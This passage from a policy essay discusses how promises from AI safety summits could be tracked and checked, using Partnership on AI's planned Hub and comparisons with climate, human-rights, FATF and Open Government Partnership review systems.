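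Organisations will report their own actions, progress and results in the Hub. The annual report is meant to check these accounts by assessing whether the actions have had real effects. According to Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, a working group that includes people from outside the partner network will guide the report's methods.

The tracker has no public results on the summits yet. The Hub is due to open to the public in spring 2027, and the organisation has said only that it will "begin" to track summit outcomes and add them over time. Its named early contributors are a BBC production unit and a project at the think tank New America, not governments. If the Hub opens on time, officials will have a few weeks or months to look at it before the Geneva summit.

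Independence may become a problem because several companies that signed the Seoul commitments helped to found the organisation, and partners are helping to pay for the new projects. An early test will be whether the Hub lists the Seoul signatories that never published a safety framework. That information is already public, so the Hub would have little excuse for omitting it.

No private tracker can make a government answer, but one could still do a lot of useful work before governments agree on anything. It could start by listing every promise from the four summits and what each one lacks to be checkable.

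### Would governments promise less, or refuse to sign?

Negotiators can reasonably object that if someone will check a promise, governments may weaken it until they cannot fail to keep it, and that many governments will not sign it if it stays demanding.

The human rights reviews offer some support for the fear of weaker promises. Edward McMahon's *The Universal Periodic Review: A Work in Progress* (2012) sorted recommendations by how much action they demanded. Governments accepted recommendations to continue existing efforts or consider something much more readily than recommendations to take a specific step. The climate agreement has a similar weakness, since governments set their own targets and can choose easy ones.

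Checking strengthens the temptation to make easy promises, because governments want a high score. The Open Government Partnership has the best answer so far. Its researchers rate how much each commitment would change and, separately, whether the government completed it, so a trivial promise gets a poor mark for ambition even when the government keeps it in full. An AI register could expose shallow promises in the same way by adding a column where the reviewer records what the government was already doing when it signed.

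Climate diplomacy provides the best evidence for the objection that stricter terms discourage countries from signing. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a rich country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave. Governments left penalties out of the Paris agreement, and nearly all of them joined. But the United States has left that agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, so leaving out penalties does not guarantee that every country stays.

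FATF has almost worldwide reach, even though it is the strictest of the four systems, because a country cannot escape it by refusing to join. Members can assess and list the country anyway, and its banks need to do business with theirs. An AI summit has no such leverage. A public register of broken promises might embarrass a minister, but it would not lead banks to charge more.

The Open Government Partnership is a fairer comparison, since membership is voluntary and members can leave with few consequences. It had independent reviewers almost from the start, yet it grew from eight countries to more than 70, and few have left. Its members are not typical, though, because a country has to meet minimum standards of openness to join, and neither China nor Russia belongs. On this evidence, a checkable AI promise could attract several dozen governments, but probably not all 90 that endorsed the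 New Delhi text.

Switzerland could keep a general declaration that everyone can endorse and add an annex of specific promises, each with its own list of signatories. The nuclear summits' gift baskets worked in much the same way. If 30 governments signed the promise on electricity figures, suppliers would have to measure their systems for 30 customers, and other buyers could ask for the same figures. The 60 governments that stayed out of the annex would lose nothing, so they would have little reason to block it.

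The host can also use the list of speakers to encourage reporting, which needs no treaty. At the UN's Climate Ambition Summit in September 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres reserved the speaking slots for leaders with new and serious plans, and neither the United States nor China was on the programme. The host of an AI summit could similarly let governments that had filed their reports speak first in the leaders' session. The rule would be harder to apply to the United States or China, because their presence is much of the reason to attend. But a prime minister from a middle-sized country who wants to be seen on stage in Geneva might well check beforehand that the ministry has filed its report.
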